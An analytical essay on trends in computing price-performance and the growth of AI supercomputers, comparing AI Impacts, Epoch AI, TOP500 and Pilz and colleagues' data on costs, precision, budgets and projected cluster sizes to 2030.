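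At low precision the price is far lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. This unit multiplies operations by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts as eight. At that price, 10^18 operations per second cost about $5.7 million at 8 bits and $2.9 million at 4 bits. These figures assume peak speed and cover only the chips, not the servers, network or building. Even with these favourable assumptions, the price is three to six times the $1 million that the corrected forecast gave for 2026. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's figure for recent growth, $1 million would be enough in about 2028 at 4 bits and 2030 at 8 bits.

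The price of computing that applies to brain emulation depends on the precision the model needs. When Sandberg and Bostrom estimated memory, they allowed one byte, or 8 bits, for each variable of a neuron. But a variable that can be stored in 8 bits may still need more precise arithmetic to be updated accurately. In a footnote, they mentioned a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already delivered a gigaflop/s for $0.20, and thought that emulation could gain several orders of magnitude if it could run on such hardware.

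### AI Impacts and the four-year rate

In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years. This is much faster than the commodity trend.

It based this on four earlier sources. The economist William Nordhaus had found growth of about 80 percent a year since 1980, or tenfold every four years. Figures compiled by Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber showed the same rate from 2000 to 2014, and a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware showed tenfold growth every three years since 1997. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 3.5 years in the most recent period.

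These sources are less independent than they look. Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec's price curve, and Muehlhauser and Rieber indirectly did the same. AI Impacts called the Wikipedia table "dubious" after spending half an hour failing to substantiate its 2015 figure. Only the Muehlhauser and Rieber series and the Wikipedia table ran past 2002, so the evidence that the four-year rate had continued into the 2010s was weak.

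In 2017 AI Impacts checked more recent prices and found a tenfold gain in speed per dollar only every 10 to 16 years. It measured the peak speed of graphics processing units (GPUs) in 32-bit arithmetic, choosing GPUs because they offered the most speed per dollar. Progress among the cheapest cards appeared to fall between half an order of magnitude in eight years, equivalent to tenfold in 16, and a full order of magnitude in ten. Data from PassMark, which publishes benchmark results and prices, implied a tenfold gain every 12 years.

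The apparent slowdown from four years to twelve may not be real. The older series mostly measure processors in MIPS, and AI Impacts acknowledged that the change of measure might explain some of the difference. It found no slowing within the period from 2011 to 2017. It also warned that it had looked for errors in its work when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors were probably biased towards believable results.

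### Prices of the top supercomputers

AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) applied the method to the top of the TOP500. It found prices for nine of the ten fastest machines and divided each by the machine's Rmax. Sunway TaihuLight was the cheapest, at $2.94 per gigaflop/s. The best price had roughly halved in four to five years, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 13 to 17 years.

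AI Impacts did not put much weight on this. It took the speeds from TOP500 but the prices from "a variety of less credible sources", and it called the slope ambiguous with so few points. Japan's K computer of 2011 cost substantially more per gigaflop/s than earlier machines.

Better sources would not have helped much, because a supercomputer rarely has a clear price. The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too* (2018) warns that contracts may include storage, software, services or a later upgrade, and that vendors often break even at best. The American machine Aurora is an extreme case. It looks very cheap per gigaflop/s because Intel wrote off $300 million of a $500 million contract after long delays.

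The prices can be compared with those warnings in mind. The first two are in 2023 dollars and the rest are in the dollars of the time. TaihuLight's total is calculated from AI Impacts' figure, and Summit's from The Next Platform's estimate of $1,000 per teraflop/s of peak speed.

| Machine | Year | Rmax | Price | Per gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.338 teraflop/s | $72 million | $54,000 |
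| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.026 petaflop/s | $140 million | $136 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 93 petaflop/s | $273 million | $2.94 |
| Summit | 2018 | 122.3 petaflop/s | $207 million | $1.69 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.102 exaflop/s | $600 million | $0.54 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.742 exaflop/s | $600 million | $0.34 |

From TaihuLight to El Capitan the price fell tenfold every nine years. AI Impacts' rate of 13 to 17 years would have put it between $0.66 and $0.94 at the end of 2024, two to three times too high. The old four-year rate would have put it at two cents, some 15 times too low. (El Capitan has since improved to 1.809 exaflop/s, as Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, reports, but this lowers its price per gigaflop/s by only a cent.)

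The price of conventional 64-bit speed may turn out to have reached a low point with El Capitan. The Next Platform expects a fixed budget to buy considerably less of that speed in the coming machines, because demand from AI has made GPUs more expensive.

### How much depends on precision and the type of chip

AI Impacts was puzzled that a gigaflop/s cost about a hundred times as much on TaihuLight as on certain GPUs. The GPU figures were peak speeds, but that explained only a factor of about two. Numerical precision probably explains most of the rest. AI Impacts noted elsewhere that many GPUs were up to 32 times slower at the 64-bit precision LINPACK uses than at 32-bit precision. A 32-fold slowdown and the factor of two multiply to about 64, which leaves less than a factor of two for the network, the storage and everything else in a supercomputer.

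Precision affects growth rates as well as prices. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025 is equivalent to a tenfold gain in 5.8 years, about twice as fast as AI Impacts' fastest estimate for GPUs in 2017. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) helps explain the difference by separating three kinds of arithmetic. Price-performance grew tenfold in 17 years at 32 bits and in 10 years at 16 bits. It grew tenfold in 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, the operation that AI chips perform in bulk on special matrix units. On a logarithmic scale, going from 32 to 16 bits covers about half the gap between 17 years and Epoch AI's 5.8, and the matrix units more than cover the rest.

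That split is rough, and Epoch AI objected that the figure for matrix arithmetic seemed to rest on only nine data points. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fitted data on 470 GPUs and found that price-performance at 32 bits improved tenfold every 8.2 years, with no significant difference at 16 bits. Part of the disagreement arises because AI Impacts followed the cheapest hardware at each date, while Epoch AI fitted a line through all the cards. When Epoch AI kept only the cards with the best price-performance each month, the time for a tenfold improvement rose to 9.8 years.

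Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which covers only NVIDIA's data-centre chips. They counted matrix units at every precision where a chip had them.

| Chips | Arithmetic | Period | Tenfold time, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GPUs | 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 17 years |
| Cheapest GPUs | 16-bit | 2015–2020 | 10 years |
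| Cheapest GPUs | 16-bit, matrix units | 2015–2020 | 5 years |
| 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 8.2 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 6.7 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 8.5 years |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs with few 64-bit units | 64-bit | 2008–2025 | 48 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | Bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 5.8 years |

When the 16-bit and 32-bit figures both use matrix units, the gap between them shrinks to less than two years. The type of chip and its matrix units therefore seem to matter more than the step from 32 to 16 bits. This conclusion does not extend to the step to 64 bits, which is the one that separates AI hardware from the TOP500.

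Epoch AI's rate counts bit-operations, so the move to shorter number formats does not explain the growth. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations, which leaves the count of bit-operations unchanged. But the rate covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a tenfold increase every 4.5 to 7.5 years. A longer comparison supports the central figure. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, or a tenfold increase every 5.7 years.

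It is less clear whether the pace can last. AI Impacts suggested in 2020 that the fast gains at 16 bits might be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic. Designers can make this shift only once, and there is little 64-bit hardware left to reassign. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed on Nvidia's top chips has fallen since 2022 and that the B300 of 2025 has very few 64-bit units.

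### Carey's use of the range

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used AI Impacts' rates to ask how long the growth of AI experiments could continue before they became unaffordable. OpenAI had found that the computation in the largest experiments doubled every 3.5 months, or grew tenfold every 0.97 years. For the fall in prices, Carey took a tenfold time H of 4 to 12 years, from the long-run rate to the one in PassMark's data. The cost of the largest experiment then grows tenfold every

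1 / (1/0.97 − 1/H) years

which is 1.28 years for H = 4 and 1.05 for H = 12. Carey's own figures are 1.4 and 1.1, because the calculation uses 0.97 where it should have 1/0.97. The slip changes the results by only a few months.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program and the largest experiment at the time, had cost about $10 million. If the American government spent one percent of GDP on a single experiment, as it had on the Manhattan Project, the trend would reach that limit of $200 billion in five to six years. A technology company able to spend $20 billion would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Allowing for specialised hardware that cut prices by a further factor of 1,000, Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

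The Roadmap's 10^18 FLOP/s is also the median of the brain estimates that AI Impacts had collected. Running a model at that rate for the 18 years of a childhood takes about 5.7 × 10^26 operations. Carey expected the largest experiment to exceed that total within 3.5 years if the trend held.

AI Impacts' uncertainty about prices made little difference to Carey's answer. A threefold range in H changes the growth of costs by only about a fifth, because experiments were growing much faster than prices were falling. At OpenAI's rate, experiments would become more than 1,000 times larger in three years. Even on the four-year price trend, falling prices would offset less than a factor of six of that growth, so developers would have to spend about 200 times as much per experiment.

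## Why the largest AI clusters outgrew the list

Carey's calculation left spending as the main unknown. Four years later, the software researcher Derek Jones looked for an upper limit on the computing power available for training AI models. He expected the largest training systems to grow about as fast as the TOP500, but they grew much faster.

### Jones's limit

Jones's *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (Shape of Code, 2022) calculated the compute used in a training run by multiplying the computers' speed by the training time. This assumes that the program uses all the speed the hardware can supply, which Jones called a "huge assumption". Training GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, equivalent to 3,640 days at one petaflop/s. Jones put this at "around a few days on a top 8 supercomputer". At LINPACK speed, that is roughly true only of the fastest machine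 of the time, Fugaku, which would have needed eight days at 442 petaflop/s. Summit, in second place at 148.6 petaflop/s, would have needed more than three weeks.

Jones then sorted 106 AI models by where their developers probably got the computing power. He assigned 18 to computers the researchers already had, 74 to rented cloud computers and 14 to systems built for the purpose. He argued that cloud training would grow only as fast as prices fell, because research grants were unlikely to keep rising substantially. He thought someone with about £100 million to spend, plus £10 million a year for electricity, would do better to build a supercomputer. He considered the growth of the TOP500 "probably a good indicator" for these purpose-built systems, and noted that it seemed to be slowing. He expected hardware faults to set the final limit, because a large enough machine spends much of its time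 recovering from them, but he gave no figure for that limit.

His growth rate can be checked. The list's No. 1 has become about 1.4 times as fast each year since 2013, and the largest training runs have also lasted 1.4 times as long each year. Together, these two trends would have let the number of operations in a training run roughly double every year. It actually grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025). Over four years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 20. At its LINPACK speed, El Capitan would take 650 days to complete a run 311 times (4.2^4) the size of GPT-3's.

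Jones allowed that specialised chips might do better than the GPUs of 2022. His larger mistake was to judge spending on AI by what researchers could usually get. Moravec had reasoned the same way when he thought nobody would buy a top supercomputer for AI.

### Five hundred AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues measured the purpose-built systems directly. They ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked every candidate by hand. They also included company announcements and TOP500 machines with many GPUs. A system qualified if its AI chips were on one campus and had at least one percent of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. They found 501 qualifying systems.

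The speeds are each chip's advertised peak speed multiplied by the number of chips, so they resemble Rpeak more than Rmax. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Coverage is better for the systems that matter most here, since the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

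The growth rates below come from curves fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to that growth (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). Power use doubled every year, and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Since cost rose faster than the number of chips, hardware cost per chip must have risen by nearly a fifth each year.

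Companies' share of the total speed rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The real shift may be larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The leading company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so the speed of the biggest cluster is only a rough guide to the computing power used to train a single model.

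### How large the gap is

AI supercomputer performance that doubles every nine months doubles eight times in six years, a 256-fold increase. From June 2019 to June 2025, the performance of the list's No. 1 system grew 12-fold, from Summit's 148.6 petaflop/s to the 1.742 exaflop/s that insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports for El Capitan. On these figures, AI supercomputers outgrew the list's No. 1 system by a factor of about 22.

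That comparison overstates what happened at the very top, because it compares a trend fitted to many machines with the record of a single one. Summit was also the fastest AI supercomputer in 2019, with a 16-bit peak of 3.46 exaflop/s. (A footnote by Pilz and colleagues misprints this as ten times higher, but their table is correct.) In March 2025 the fastest was Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Tennessee. It had 200,000 chips and a peak of 198 exaflop/s.

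| Measure | Start | End | Growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 No. 1, Rmax | Summit, June 2019 | El Capitan, June 2025 | 12-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Fastest AI supercomputer, 16-bit peak | Summit, June 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | 57-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Leading AI supercomputers, fitted curve | 2019 | 2025 | 256-fold in six years | 2.5-fold |

Summit was well above the curve in 2019, so the rest of the leading group had to grow more to catch up. If we compare only the leaders, the gap to explain in early 2025 is a factor of five.

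Pilz and colleagues compare their figure of 2.5-fold growth a year with 1.45-fold a year for the list's No. 1 machine between 1994 and 2023, which they took from another paper. The 1.45-fold figure looks too low for that period, since the speeds of the No. 1 machines have grown 1.7-fold a year since 1993. It is about right for the years since 2019.

### Budgets

Summit cost about $200 million, and Frontier and El Capitan cost $600 million each. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. Relative to Summit, the top machine on the list therefore became three times as expensive, while the top AI supercomputer became 35 times as expensive. That 12-fold difference is more than enough to explain a fivefold gap in speed.

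The difference in budget is more than enough to explain the difference in speed. El Capitan has 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit speed for 9 percent of its price, so the government machine delivers more performance per dollar even by the measure that suits AI. Part of this advantage may come from errors in the price estimates. Pilz and colleagues expect their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases, and they suspect that public buyers get larger discounts. But even if Colossus cost only a third as much as estimated, its budget would still be about four times El Capitan's, which would account for most of the gap in speed.

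Companies that had found AI products they could sell paid for the largest AI clusters. In 2019, the largest supercomputers served many kinds of science, and their budgets grew slowly. After GPT-3 and the programming assistant Copilot, investors had reason to expect revenue from a bigger cluster, and each round of better models attracted more users and more investment.

### Precision

Developers train AI models mostly at 16 bits or fewer, while LINPACK uses 64-bit arithmetic. A newer benchmark, HPL-MxP, shows how much this difference affects a single machine's measured speed. It solves the same kind of system of equations but does most of the work at low precision, then repeatedly corrects the solution until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one.

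*AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* (Ferreira) gives both scores for El Capitan. HPE (2025) gives them for Frontier, which it built, and TOP500 (2026) gives them for LineShine.

| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

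LineShine has no GPUs and gains much less from low precision, so it drops from first place to fourth.

Precision greatly affects any comparison of performance levels. Colossus's 198 exaflop/s is 114 times El Capitan's Rmax, but most of that gap comes from comparing a 16-bit peak with a measured 64-bit speed. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is about 44 exaflop/s, 25 times its Rmax, so Colossus is 4.5 times as fast when both are compared by 16-bit peak.

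Measuring performance at 16 bits instead of by Rmax makes almost no difference to growth since 2019. The increase from Summit to El Capitan is 12.6-fold instead of 11.7-fold, because Summit's Nvidia chips already had 16-bit matrix units, which made its 16-bit peak 23 times its Rmax. Pilz and colleagues attribute the divergence to AI-specific chips and investment. The explanation about chips may hold over the list's long history, when most machines ran on ordinary processors, but Summit and El Capitan both use AI-specific chips.

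The move from 16-bit to 8-bit precision has had a somewhat larger effect. When each chip is counted at its fastest precision, the performance of the leading company systems grew 3.0-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of nearly two over six years.

### Coverage

Submitting a machine to the TOP500 is voluntary, and a company that rents out its cluster or trains models on it has little reason to do so. Running the LINPACK benchmark takes machine time and engineers' time, and competitors learn from the result how large the system is. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls the benchmark a distraction for the owners of private clusters.

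Microsoft's Eagle is an exception. It runs on Nvidia H100 chips in the company's Azure cloud and ranks seventh at 561.2 petaflop/s. It is only 27 percent faster than Fugaku on LINPACK but nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit precision, because Fugaku has no GPUs.

Colossus uses chips of the same generation as Eagle's, so Eagle's result also gives a rough estimate of what Colossus would have scored. At 8-bit precision, Colossus has about 14 times Eagle's peak, so the same efficiency would give it an Rmax of about 7.7 exaflop/s, more than four times El Capitan's. With that entry, the list's top speed would have grown 52-fold since Summit, close to the 57-fold growth of AI supercomputers. The estimate of 7.7 exaflop/s is probably somewhat high, because keeping 200,000 chips busy on one system of equations is harder than keeping Eagle's busy. But Colossus would have taken first place even at half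 that speed.

Either machines missing from the list or company budgets could therefore account for nearly the whole gap. The two explanations are compatible. A machine of that size existed in 2025 because a company had the money to build it, and El Capitan was No. 1 because the company chose not to submit its machine to the list.

Many Chinese systems are also missing from the list. China had 227 systems on it in November 2019, according to CDRinfo, and 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Pilz and colleagues date the end of Chinese submissions to 2022 and presume that the owners wanted to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. insideHPC wrote in November 2025 that China had several exascale machines that it did not enter. China entered LineShine in 2026, but no other large system. These absences probably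 distort the count of systems and the lower ranks more than the growth at the top. The Chinese machine OceanLight led the AI dataset in 2021, but Frontier was more than twice as fast a year later.

Not every absentee is Chinese or commercial. The Next Platform mentions that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycotts the list too.

### The case for keeping the list

In the TOP500's favor, it has applied one test for 33 years and records speeds that machines actually reached. The AI dataset covers six years, misses at least four fifths of the capacity, and relies on press reports and advertised peaks. A single new entry can noticeably change its results. The dataset can also miss the fastest system. Its fastest for June 2024 is a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s, but Epoch AI now credits a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s by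 that August. A LINPACK score also proves that the whole machine can work on one problem, which a count of chips on a campus does not.

These are good reasons to prefer the list for the history of scientific computing, but they matter less for AI because errors of this size barely affect a growth rate. If the true speed of Colossus were half the estimate, the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer would still have grown 1.8-fold a year since 2019, against 1.5-fold for the list's No. 1. The list's coverage is also less consistent than its test, since it lost more than 200 Chinese systems in seven years and never included most company clusters.

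Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the combined computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The list's combined computing power has grown more slowly, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

### Testing the new trend

Pilz and colleagues extended their curves to June 2030, when the leading AI supercomputer would have two million chips and a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. They also gave values for the years in between, so a first check of the forecast is already possible. The table gives speed in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the speed of one H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

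| Date | Projection | Largest site, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 760,000 (Meta's Prometheus, from late May) |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1.1 million (Colossus 2, already from July 2026) |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028) |
| June 2030 | 20 million | – |

The largest sites are about a year ahead of the projection. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months on the earlier curve. Colossus 2 has around 440,000 chips if it uses Nvidia's B200 or B300, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. That is also well above the 300,000 projected for June 2026.

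The records cover only two years, though, and plans for the next two suggest slower growth. The largest site would grow from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling every ten months. At that rate it would reach 20 million in early 2030, just soon enough to meet the forecast. Some future sites may be missing from the data, and some planned ones will be late. Some large sites also serve several companies. Epoch AI names SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so its full capacity is not necessarily available for one training run.

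The estimates behind such figures are indirect. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. From the number, type and size of the cooling units, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings held. Counting only the three buildings that were running, they estimated about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

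Even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2, which has about 14 times the central estimate. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China; Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. China therefore appears to be more than a factor of ten behind the US in its largest AI sites, despite having the fastest machine on the TOP500. When that machine, LineShine, took first place, experts told Reuters that the result may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

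Chip supply alone should not stop the projection. Pilz and colleagues estimate that two million chips would be between 1 and 27 percent of a year's production in 2030. But chip supply probably can't sustain seven-month doublings for long. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. If sales continue at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards it, and a site that doubled every seven months would need an ever larger share of the world's chips.

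Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the tighter limit. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies may respond by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The speed of the largest site would then understate the computing power a developer can use, and forecasters would have to estimate each company's total capacity instead.
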